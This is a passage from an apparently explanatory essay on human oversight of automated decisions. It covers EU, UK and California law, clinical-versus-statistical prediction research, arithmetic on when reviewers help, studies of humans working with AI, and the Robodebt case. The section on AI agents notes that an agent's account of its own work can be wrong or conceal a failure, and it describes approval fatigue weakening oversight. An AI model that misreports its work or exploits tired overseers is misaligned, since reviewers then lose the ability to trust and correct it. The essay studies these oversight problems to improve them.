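This right comes from the GDPR's rules on access to data, but the Court connected it to Article 22, since people can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand.

### The proposal to loosen the rule

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws proposed in 2025, would make the contract exception easier to use. At present, an equally effective human alternative can be a reason to find that automation was not necessary for the contract. Under the proposal, such an alternative would no longer be enough by itself.

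*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the change to the Uber case. The study concluded that Uber could have argued more easily that automated fraud detection was necessary, even if a person could have made the decision. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) fears that automation could become lawful simply because a company had built its business around it. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), which campaigns against parts of the package, but her reading fits the wording of the proposed test.

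A draft that circulated among the member states in early 2026 appeared to remove the Commission's proposed change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By October the member states had agreed their negotiating position in the Council. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists the main changes in that position and does not mention Article 22. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) covers more than 1,000 amendments tabled there on data protection and online privacy. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording, but the Commission's version could return.

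Ponce Del Castillo (2026) notes in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* that platform workers have further protection under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which has its own rules on human oversight and human review. She warns that weaker GDPR rights would still make it harder for these workers to gather evidence.

### Britain and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with provisions that allow solely automated significant decisions on almost any lawful basis. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so having a person approve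 the output without considering it should not be enough to avoid the safeguards.

British law has therefore dropped its presumption against machines making such decisions. It now focuses on what people can do about a decision afterwards.

California, by contrast, has legislated against firing workers by algorithm. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first bill in October 2025, calling its rules overly broad. He signed a successor, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as the first such law in the United States.

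Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not, from 1 July 2027, rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if that person cannot corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

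The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed the result. The employee can ask for a description of their data that the system used. In a legal action over the human check, once there is proof that the employer used a system, the employer has to show either that it complied or that it did not rely primarily on the system.

The human check may be weak. A reviewer may corroborate the output using the same data that produced it, which might reveal a miscalculation but not a false record. The law doesn't require anyone to hear the employee's side first. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and unions can waive the protections in a collective agreement that meets certain conditions.

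Earlier drafts went further, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. They covered "workers" and the deactivation of accounts, and at one stage would have let workers sue for damages. The duties in the final version cover employees who face discipline or dismissal, and the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce them. The final version may therefore not help platform drivers like the four at Uber.

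### Huq's case for a well-calibrated machine

The legal scholar Aziz Huq thinks that a general right to a human decision is a mistake. Susienka cites his 2020 article as support for such a right, but it argues against one. Huq examines four possible grounds:

- accuracy across the whole population;
- people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons;
- the need for the state to reason properly about individuals;
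- harmful side effects on others.

He finds that none of them justifies a general right. He proposes instead a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

A fraud score is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely to be fraudulent really are. Part of Huq's argument is that machines can improve, so a right to a human decision might block changes that would serve people better. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* adds, in its summary of his argument, that there is no reason to prefer human errors unless machine errors are harder to correct. Huq concedes that machines may be unable to match people at some decisions. How often machines decide better is a separate, empirical question.

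Appeals to a person can also make decisions worse. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* imagines a school system in which mostly wealthy parents challenge low grades that their children deserved. If human reviewers give in, the total number of errors goes up. The essay concludes that review should cover the tool's overall performance as well as single cases.

But suppose the benefits office stops payments to every claimant with a fraud score of 80%. Even when the score is well calibrated, one in five of those claimants is honest. An audit of the tool would not explain to an honest claimant why she lost her income. Calibration also doesn't determine where to set the cut-off. Susienka makes a similar point about a bank that turns away some reliable borrowers to avoid risky ones. Deciding how many honest people may lose their payments to catch one fraudster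 is a moral choice, and those people can reasonably ask for a justification.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers a way to make the honest claimant's complaint precise, by considering how far a rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain its result is and how much harm it could do. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted and leave out the rest. For example, a transfer into a claimant's account may look like hidden income until she explains that her sister sent it to pay for a funeral.

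People need reasons and a chance to answer however accurate the system becomes. Even if only one claimant in a thousand is honest, she has an explanation that nobody has heard. The problem of wealthy appellants is a reason to make appeals easier for everyone else, or to review every stopped payment automatically, but a weak reason to abolish appeals. However, Solove and Matsumi warn that people often review an algorithm's output badly.

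None of this requires a person to make the first decision. Software could stop the payment and give the kind of explanation that the Court demanded in the Austrian case, and a person could then hear any challenge, much as British law now allows. Only the recognition argument is a reason for a person to decide from the start. It is most convincing for criminal sentences, because a sentence condemns the defendant as well as setting a punishment, and a program that can calculate the number of years still can't blame anyone.

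## The case for letting the more accurate decision-maker decide

Unlike a criminal sentence, which condemns someone, most decisions that people share with software act on a prediction, such as stopping a payment because a claim is probably fraudulent or ordering a biopsy because a scan probably shows a tumour. A wrong prediction can hurt someone, and that person can fairly ask why nobody used a better method if one was available.

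Suppose the benefits office has to rule on 1,000 suspicious claims. The software alone would get 20 of them wrong, and the caseworkers alone would get 100 wrong. Leaving the rulings to the caseworkers would mean 80 more mistakes, some of which would leave honest people unable to pay their rent. A claimant who lost her flat this way would have no reason to accept the managers' explanation that their staff value having the final say, because she never agreed to bear the consequences.

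The outcome-based objection to human control is that people harmed by avoidable errors have a claim that outweighs the decision-maker's wish to decide. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, the psychologists Grove and Meehl (1996) made this argument against colleagues who found statistical prediction cold and degrading. They called that complaint "an immorality behind a moral mask". Caring about a client, they argued, means wanting what is good for the client, and a professional who knowingly picks the method less likely to help because it feels warmer is using the client for the professional's own comfort.

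The outcome view is stricter than the decide-to-delegate principle, which lets managers choose whether to delegate. Under the outcome view, managers ought to delegate once the software is clearly better, and they may take the decision back only if they expect better results.

Susienka would answer that the claimant loses something when no person has weighed her case, even if the ruling is correct. That may be so, but probably few claimants would accept five times the risk of a wrong ruling to have a person decide. The argument from accuracy is weaker when people decide for themselves, since a patient who refuses an operation that the software recommends will bear most of the risk.

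### Clinicians against formulas

The evidence behind the objection is much older than today's AI. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each of them, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They predicted success slightly better than the count did but failure much worse, and they left many cases undecided.

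In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both, plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* collected about 20 comparisons of the two methods. In the clinical method, a person weighs the facts in their head, while in the statistical method, a formula or table combines them. The formula may use human impressions as inputs, so the methods differ in how they combine information, not in who gathers it. Meehl counted one study in the clinicians' favor, but its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie. In all the others, the formula did at least as well as the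 clinicians.

In 1996 Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies of health and human behaviour in which clinicians and a formula predicted outcomes for the same people. They counted one method as more accurate only if the gap was about as large as 60% correct against 50%. The formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly level in 64. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Their level of experience made little difference. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of the same meta-analysis, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

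In nearly half of the studies, experts did about as well as the formula, but the formula costs less to use. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a US veterans' hospital cost taxpayers at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

Consistency is part of the explanation. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings to imitate how that clinician weighed the profile. Every equation diagnosed patients better than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the clinician's own weighting without the variation from case to case.

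### When a reviewer improves on the system

Organisations often have a person check the system's output to get the strengths of both, but they still have to choose when the two disagree, as Grove and Meehl argued. If the formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the school can't both admit and reject him. It has to act on one prediction, and what matters is how often it acts on the correct one.

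For a yes-or-no decision, simple algebra gives the answer. Let *p* be the probability that the system's output is right. The reviewer overrides wrong outputs at rate *h* and right outputs at rate *f*. After review, a decision is correct either because the system was right and the reviewer left it alone, or because the system was wrong and the reviewer overrode it:

accuracy after review = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*h*

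Review helps if this is greater than *p*. Subtracting *p* from both sides leaves (1 − *p*)*h* > *pf*, meaning that the reviewer must correct more mistakes than they introduce. Rearranged, the condition is:

*h*/*f* > *p*/(1 − *p*)

In the benefits office, caseworkers rule only on claims the software has flagged, so *p* is the share of flags that are right. Suppose the caseworkers overturn half of the wrong flags (*h* = 0.5) and one in twenty of the right ones (*f* = 0.05). They are then ten times as likely to overturn a wrong flag as a right one (*h*/*f* = 10). The table shows what happens to 1,000 flagged claims.

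| Share of flags that are right | Wrong flags overturned | Right flags overturned | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 250 | 25 | 0.725 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 45 | 0.905 |
| 0.98 | 10 | 49 | 0.941 |

At 90% accuracy the caseworkers barely reduce the number of mistakes, and at 98% they nearly triple it, from 20 to 59. They are as skilled in the last row as in the first, but they have fewer errors to catch and more correct flags to overturn by mistake. To break even at 98%, caseworkers who still caught half of the errors could overturn only about one correct flag in a hundred.

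The relevant *p* can be much lower than the software's advertised accuracy. Suppose that 2% of claims are fraudulent and that the software correctly classifies 98% of fraudulent claims and 98% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it will flag nearly all of the 20 fraudulent ones and about 20 of the 980 honest ones. About half of its flags are then wrong, which puts the office in the first row of the table, where review helps a great deal.

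In the purest form of automation bias, the reviewer accepts every output, so *h* = *f* = 0 and accuracy stays at *p*. A reviewer can be less accurate than the system only by rejecting too many correct outputs. Telling caseworkers to be more sceptical may not help, since scepticism is likely to raise *f* along with *h*.

So far every mistake has counted the same, but stopping an honest claimant's income is usually worse than paying one fraudulent claim. If it is *C* times as bad, each wrong flag overturned counts *C* times, and the condition becomes *h*/*f* > *p*/((1 − *p*)*C*). With the same caseworkers and flags that are right 98% of the time, the office would pay 49 fraudulent claims for every 10 honest people spared, so review reduces total harm when *C* is above 4.9. A legislature could reasonably accept that tradeoff, because a household can lose its home over a missed payment and the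 state faces no comparable harm from paying a fraudulent claim.

Human review can also do more harm than good if the mistakes it introduces are worse than those it corrects. Suppose software flags possible tumours, half of its alerts are false, and dismissing a real cancer is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up test. Of every 1,000 flagged patients, reviewers as good as the caseworkers would spare 250 a needless test but dismiss 25 cancers. They would raise accuracy from 50% to 72.5% but do twice as much harm as good. So an organisation has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is before it can decide whether human review is worthwhile.

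### What experiments on people working with AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares the performance of humans and AI working together with that of whichever does better alone. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

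Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By this measure, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation that cared only about the measured outcome would, on average, have done better to rely on the stronger party alone.

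The average covers two very different situations. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made results worse than using the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from a single study, with the same design, suggest why. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. With bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

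In the bird task, the AI alone got 27 of every 100 answers wrong, while people working with it got only 10 wrong. The override formula implies that people corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, and more if they spoiled any of its right answers. In the hotel review task, people spoiled at least four more right answers per 100 than they corrected wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. People who couldn't recognise fake reviews would therefore have had little chance of noticing when the AI misjudged one.

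This is a problem for human oversight as a safeguard, because people are worst at checking a system on the tasks where it outperforms them, and organisations have most reason to automate those tasks. The usual aids, showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence, made no significant difference to the results.

The experiments varied enormously, though, so the average is weak evidence about any particular office. They measured accuracy, error and quality on tasks that researchers had chosen, and some participants were online crowdworkers with little at stake. These measures also leave out whatever else people value in a human decision. If a law requires a person to decide, the fair comparison is between that person working with AI and working alone, and in that comparison AI helped.

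Those experiments mostly tested older systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) examined generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35).

The second figure is less reliable because it comes from only 171 results. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The analysis also combines gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality. Still, better systems alone do not appear to have removed the problem.

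Pairs of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, and this time explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Neither finding shows cause and effect, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments with a fixed division of labour, too few for a firm result.

Both meta-analyses measure how well the pair performed, but they don't separate errors that people missed from correct outputs that people rejected, so they can't supply *h* and *f* for a given office. Research on how reviewers behave gives some clues. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews this research and reports that people tend to go along with an AI's decision more readily when they see it before forming their own view. Users take fluent prose or citations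 as a sign of accuracy, and experienced programmers assume that code is correct because it has passed its automated tests. These shortcuts save time and are usually right, which is presumably why people keep using them.

### What an overseer needs

If *h* and *f* determine whether review helps, the practical task is to raise *h* without raising *f*. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a problem of detecting a signal among noise. The overseer needs cues that something is wrong, and must notice them and interpret them correctly. The overseer must then be able to intervene, and the circumstances must allow it.

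A fraud-detection system might treat money that a claimant's sister sent for a funeral as hidden income. The caseworker can catch this mistake only if her screen shows the transfer and not just a fraud score. She also has to spot the transfer among three months of bank entries and know that a single payment from a relative is weak evidence of a second income.

An overseer may still do nothing if her manager expects sixty rulings a day and queries every override. Gaube and colleagues single out long periods of passive monitoring, which people do badly, and productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. The worst arrangement makes the overseer responsible for preventing harm without giving her the means to do so, because it also leads everyone else to believe that somebody is in control.

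Adding a second reviewer does not solve the problem if each reviewer assumes the other has checked. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of this kind between two officially designated overseers when they applied their framework to a hiring system. They also applied it to air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In each case it helped to expose gaps in the oversight arrangements, but they did not test whether filling those gaps reduces harm.

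Human oversight can have three aims, each demanding more of people than the last. The overseer may take over when the system fails, catch its individual errors, or rely on it selectively enough that the two together outperform either alone. A caseworker who can run the office by hand during a power cut may still be very poor at spotting the one wrong flag in fifty. Many codes call for human oversight without specifying which aim it should serve.

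An office can find out whether review helps without estimating *h* and *f*. Review improves accuracy exactly when more than half of all overrides are right, so the office could thoroughly investigate a random sample of overrides and count how many were right. If honest claimants' losses weigh five times as much as fraudulent payments, review breaks even when one override in six is right. The sample won't reveal the errors that reviewers miss. To measure those, the office would need to plant known mistakes among the flags and count how many its staff catch.

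Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors, and tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They admit that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Staff who know that managers count the planted errors may learn to recognize them.

### AI agents and the limits of review

A fraud score is a single output that a caseworker can spend ten minutes considering. An AI agent asked to settle a claim might search several databases, write to an employer, compare the replies and update the file before the caseworker has finished reading its plan. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing such systems is more than people can manage. The user has to pursue their own goal while approving actions, checking results and foreseeing side effects. The record of what the agent did is long, technical and scattered across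 components.

Agents commonly stop to ask for permission, but this safeguard weakens as the requests add up. People who answer dozens of them stop paying attention to what they are approving, which is known as approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues review research in which programmers treated an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. This is risky because an agent's account of its own work can be wrong or conceal a failure.

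The override formula gives another reason why approving every step works badly. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to settle a claim, gets each step right 99% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the result. If the errors are independent, only about 60% of claims are settled correctly. A caseworker who approves each step sees 99 good steps for every bad one, so her *h*/*f* must exceed 99 to improve the steps' accuracy. If she reviews finished claims instead, about 40% are wrong, so her *h*/*f* needs to exceed only about 1.5 to improve the claims' accuracy.

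The calculation makes the second method look better than it is, because a mistake at step 12 may be hard to see in the finished file. The calculation also assumes that someone can still undo the damage. Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work, shows the reviewer all the changes together, and needs explicit approval only before consequential actions. The agent could then read databases freely but would have to wait for approval before stopping anyone's payments.

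In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a further difficulty, an "irony of automation". The more a system does, the less its operators practise and the less they know about its current state, so they are least prepared when they are needed. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and add a possible feedback loop. If developers train systems on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next round of review will be worse.

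This argument comes from a position paper that draws on studies of earlier automation and early research on agents. Nobody has yet shown how strong the loop is, and the proposed remedies need testing together. But there is little dispute on the narrower question of speed. Even Gaube and colleagues, who are more hopeful about oversight, accept that real-time review may not be feasible for systems in which several agents interact.

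### Whether past accuracy carries over

Defenders of human control can reply that *p* measures only past accuracy. A system that was right about 98% of last year's flags may do much worse after benefit rules change, or once fraudsters work out what triggers it. A caseworker might notice such a change, while the software keeps applying last year's patterns.

Grove and Meehl thought it was a double standard to object to formulas on the grounds that conditions change. Change also leads experts into error, because their judgement rests on past training and experience that nobody has written down. Users can at least check a formula periodically and correct it. Grove and Meehl granted that a major change, such as a new probation law, calls for fresh studies, but they knew of no general evidence on how quickly formulas go out of date.

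The reply works better as an argument for keeping human review as insurance, and the override formula can help show when that insurance is worthwhile. If accuracy on flagged claims dropped without warning from 98% to 85%, the caseworkers from the earlier example would raise it to about 88%, a gain of a little over three percentage points. While the system works well, however, they lower accuracy by nearly four points. If all mistakes are equally bad, permanent review is worthwhile only if the system is degraded more than half of the time.

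It is cheaper to keep checking the outcomes of a random sample of claims, and bring back full review when accuracy falls, than to review every claim. That plan depends on caseworkers still being able to judge claims when full review resumes, and whether they keep that ability is a separate question.

A deeper worry about *p* is how anyone knows it. To say that a flag was right, the office needs a record of which claims were fraudulent. If that record consists of caseworkers' old rulings, a score of 98% measures agreement with those rulings, including the mistaken ones. The early studies had this problem too. In a 1941 comparison of forecasts for electroshock therapy, the hospital's own staff judged whether patients had improved, which probably made the psychiatrists' forecasts look better than they were. The scale was still much more accurate. But to show that its software is more accurate,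 the benefits office needs an independent investigation of a sample of claims, including some that the software never flagged.

### Facts the system lacks

Meehl supplied the best-known example of a good override. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but a researcher who learns that the professor has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast should disregard the formula.

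Experts naturally see "broken legs" in their own cases, meaning unusual facts that seem to justify overriding the formula. Grove and Meehl answered with the same arithmetic as the override condition. An expert and a formula score the same when they agree, so an expert who was usually right when they disagreed would beat the formula overall. The studies show that experts don't, so they tend to be wrong when they depart from the formula.

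The conclusion covers disagreements as a whole, and Grove and Meehl recognized that experts may do better in some kinds than in others. Many disagreements arise only because the expert weighs the same facts less consistently than the formula does. These could hide a smaller group in which the expert knows something decisive that the formula leaves out. Grove and Meehl suggested teaching professionals to override the formula rarely and only on clear evidence, but said in 1996 that they knew of no study that had tested this.

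A broken leg is a good reason for an override because anyone can verify it and everyone knows what follows from it. Neither is true of "He seemed evasive at interview". The funeral payment is almost as good a reason as the broken leg, since there is an undertaker's invoice and the claimant's sister can confirm the transfer. An office could allow overrides only when the caseworker names a fact missing from the software's data and attaches evidence for it. That should reduce *f* sharply and reduce *h* by less. It would also burden claimants who have a good explanation but no paperwork, so the office would have to help them find some.

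The software can't take the funeral into account unless someone asks about it. This supports human involvement, but the accuracy studies hardly address it because it concerns who gathers the facts. Meehl's work suggests that people should interview the claimant and record what they learn, and that the formula should combine the results. If relatives often help with funeral costs, the developer can add that to the software. A person would still need to act on the rare facts that nobody thought to include.

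### Mistakes repeated at scale

Software that wrongly treats payments from relatives as suspicious will be unfair to every claimant in the country who receives them, month after month, while a caseworker with the same bias affects only the people on her own list. Claimants also can't hope for a different official, because every office uses the same program.

The total number of mistakes may still be lower, and in the simplest form of the outcome view, only that total matters. But the same 200 errors are worse when they all fall on one kind of family than when they are spread at random. Average accuracy doesn't show this difference, since a system can be 98% accurate overall and wrong nearly every time about people whose relatives help them out. Those people still have a legitimate complaint, however good the results are for other claimants.

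Shared mistakes are at least easier to repair. Correcting a prejudice in a hundred caseworkers takes years of training, if it works at all, whereas a developer can fix a rule once for everyone. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and reviewers of single cases are badly placed to do so. If 10,000 flags include 200 wrong ones and a hundred caseworkers share the files equally, each will see about two wrong flags and have no way of knowing that the other 198 look the same. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look at aggregate results over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. Some problems, such as unequal treatment of groups, show up only in aggregate results.

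## The case for controlling institutions instead of relying on individual overseers

The caseworker in the benefits office can overrule a flag, but she can't change the score at which the software flags a claim, the number of files she has to clear in a day, or the contract with the developer. Her managers decided all of that before she started on the files. Critics of human oversight conclude that the principle of human autonomy is mistaken about who has power. They would make public bodies justify their software to the people they govern, instead of relying on an employee at the end of the process to catch its mistakes.

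The decide-to-delegate principle requires only that someone have the power to choose whether to automate. In the benefits office, the managers have that power, and their choice is the one that most needs checking.

### What 41 policies ask of overseers

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in the public sector. Twenty-three were laws or bills, and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned American tools that score the risk that a defendant will reoffend or that a child is being neglected. Green sorted the documents by the central idea behind their calls for oversight.

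Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that staff or judges keep their discretion. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, the standard that Britain wrote into its 2025 Act. These counts don't reliably show how common each approach is worldwide, because they cover only what one researcher found by searching, and all ten documents on the American tools are among the fourteen that stress discretion.

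Green first finds that people can't do what any of these policies require. An organisation can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. A right to human review afterwards helps only those who know about it and have the means to use it. People in many courts and police forces do have discretion, but they often use it badly. Police in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged three times as many to be correct as really were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release a defendant, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

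None of the seven policies on "meaningful" involvement defines the term. Together they suggest that overseers should be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the evidence themselves. The experiments on overseers give little reason to think that being able to disagree with the system or understanding it helps much, or that people can reliably weigh all the evidence.

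Some evidence favors individual overseers. Green cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Review can also improve decisions when enough of a system's outputs are wrong, as the override formula showed. So the evidence supports Green's proposed rule, which is to presume that oversight doesn't work until somebody shows that it does, but not the stronger claim that overseers never help.

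Green's second finding is that requiring oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. The court was worried about the tool's errors and biases, but it relied on judges' discretion to approve the tool without resolving those worries.

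This second finding would still hold if overseers were excellent. If police officers caught every false match from a facial recognition system, opponents who think the police shouldn't scan faces at all would find it harder to get their objection considered, because the city could reply that the system was under control.

Oversight also changes who takes the blame. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the officers, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

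### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without a speed reading, the autopilot disengaged and the plane's computer switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall. One of the two junior pilots then pulled the nose up, although pilots recover from a stall by pushing it down.

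The plane tilted so steeply that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. Neither pilot could feel through his own controls what the other was doing. The plane hit the water less than five minutes after the sensors froze.

American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. They gave less attention to the fact that Airbus knew the tubes on this model could ice up and had begun replacing them, but hadn't yet replaced the ones on this plane. Elish adds that under American certification rules an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can count as having failed.

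Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes and that automation has made flying much safer, but she objects that they got a larger share of the blame than they had of the control. Operators aren't always blamed in this way. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time those accidents became widely known, investigators had spent months on the causes. Elish therefore expects operators to take the blame mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. A few selected cases can show how operators come to be blamed unfairly, but they can't show how often it happens.

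In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the crash of flight 447, reversing their 2023 acquittal. According to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the court held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible". It faulted Airbus for underestimating the sensor problem and Air France for failing to train its crews, and it found no fault with the pilots. Each company was fined the maximum of €225,000, and both said they would appeal, as DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports. A court can therefore hold institutions responsible, but this conviction came 17 years after the crash and the fines were tiny for companies of that size.

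### Braverman on who gains when workers lose skill

The younger pilots on flight 447 had spent most of their careers monitoring planes that largely flew themselves. Elish treats their lack of practice as a side effect of automation. Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, gave a less innocent explanation of lost skill in his book *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974).

Craft workers have bargaining power because they know how to do the job and their managers don't. Braverman argued that employers therefore study the work, turn it into rules, and move the planning into an office, leaving workers to follow instructions. The engineer Frederick Taylor had openly recommended this, calling it scientific management. Each fragment of the job then takes less training, so the employer can pay less for it and easily replace whoever does it. In one of Braverman's examples, a machinist who used to decide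 how to cut the metal now loaded a punched tape that somebody else had programmed to run the machine tool.

If Braverman was right, keeping the caseworker in the loop gives her little real power, because her employer introduced the software to take decisions away from her. The benefits office fits this account quite well. Its managers get consistent decisions and a count of how often each caseworker disagrees with the software, and they can hire people who know less about benefits.

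Other workplace AI resembles Taylor's system less closely. Taylor's managers understood the rules they wrote, but the managers of the benefits office may not know why the software flags a claim. They have gained control over their staff but now depend on the developer. A programmer who tells an AI agent what to build is in nearly the opposite position to the machinist, because she still plans the work and the agent carries it out. She may still lose bargaining power if her employer halves the team.

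The economist Andrew Friedman objected to Braverman's thesis in 1977, arguing that employers often leave skilled workers a good deal of discretion because they benefit from the workers' cooperation. The thesis is most convincing for software that employers impose to standardise decisions, which is also the kind for which policies usually demand human oversight.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used very simple technology to claim back welfare payments. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says it was "not technically an AI system". The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight.

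Suppose a woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of a year and correctly declares no income, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. She therefore seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits, and the government demands that she repay money she was entitled to.

In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) puts the total at 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off A$1.75 billion, and a further settlement in 2025 raised this to A$2.4 billion.

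Ministers and senior officials set the scheme's rules. Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023) say its purpose was to save labour costs and recover more money. According to The Canberra Times, a former compliance officer testified that staff at the welfare agency Centrelink had previously checked differences between tax records and declared income, and had used averaging sparingly. The new scheme dropped that check and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. The change resembles those Braverman described, because a rule from above replaced a judgement that staff used to make.

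Many people objected to robodebt. Macdonald's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (2023) notes that in 2014 an assistant director, Tenille Collins, expressed reservations that the proposal was going ahead without testing. Other public servants felt silenced, and some left. Recipients had to find payslips from years before, and the letters they received did not explain how the debt had arisen, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*. Some recipients appealed and won, which cancelled their own debts but did not change the rule. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme stayed in place despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging.

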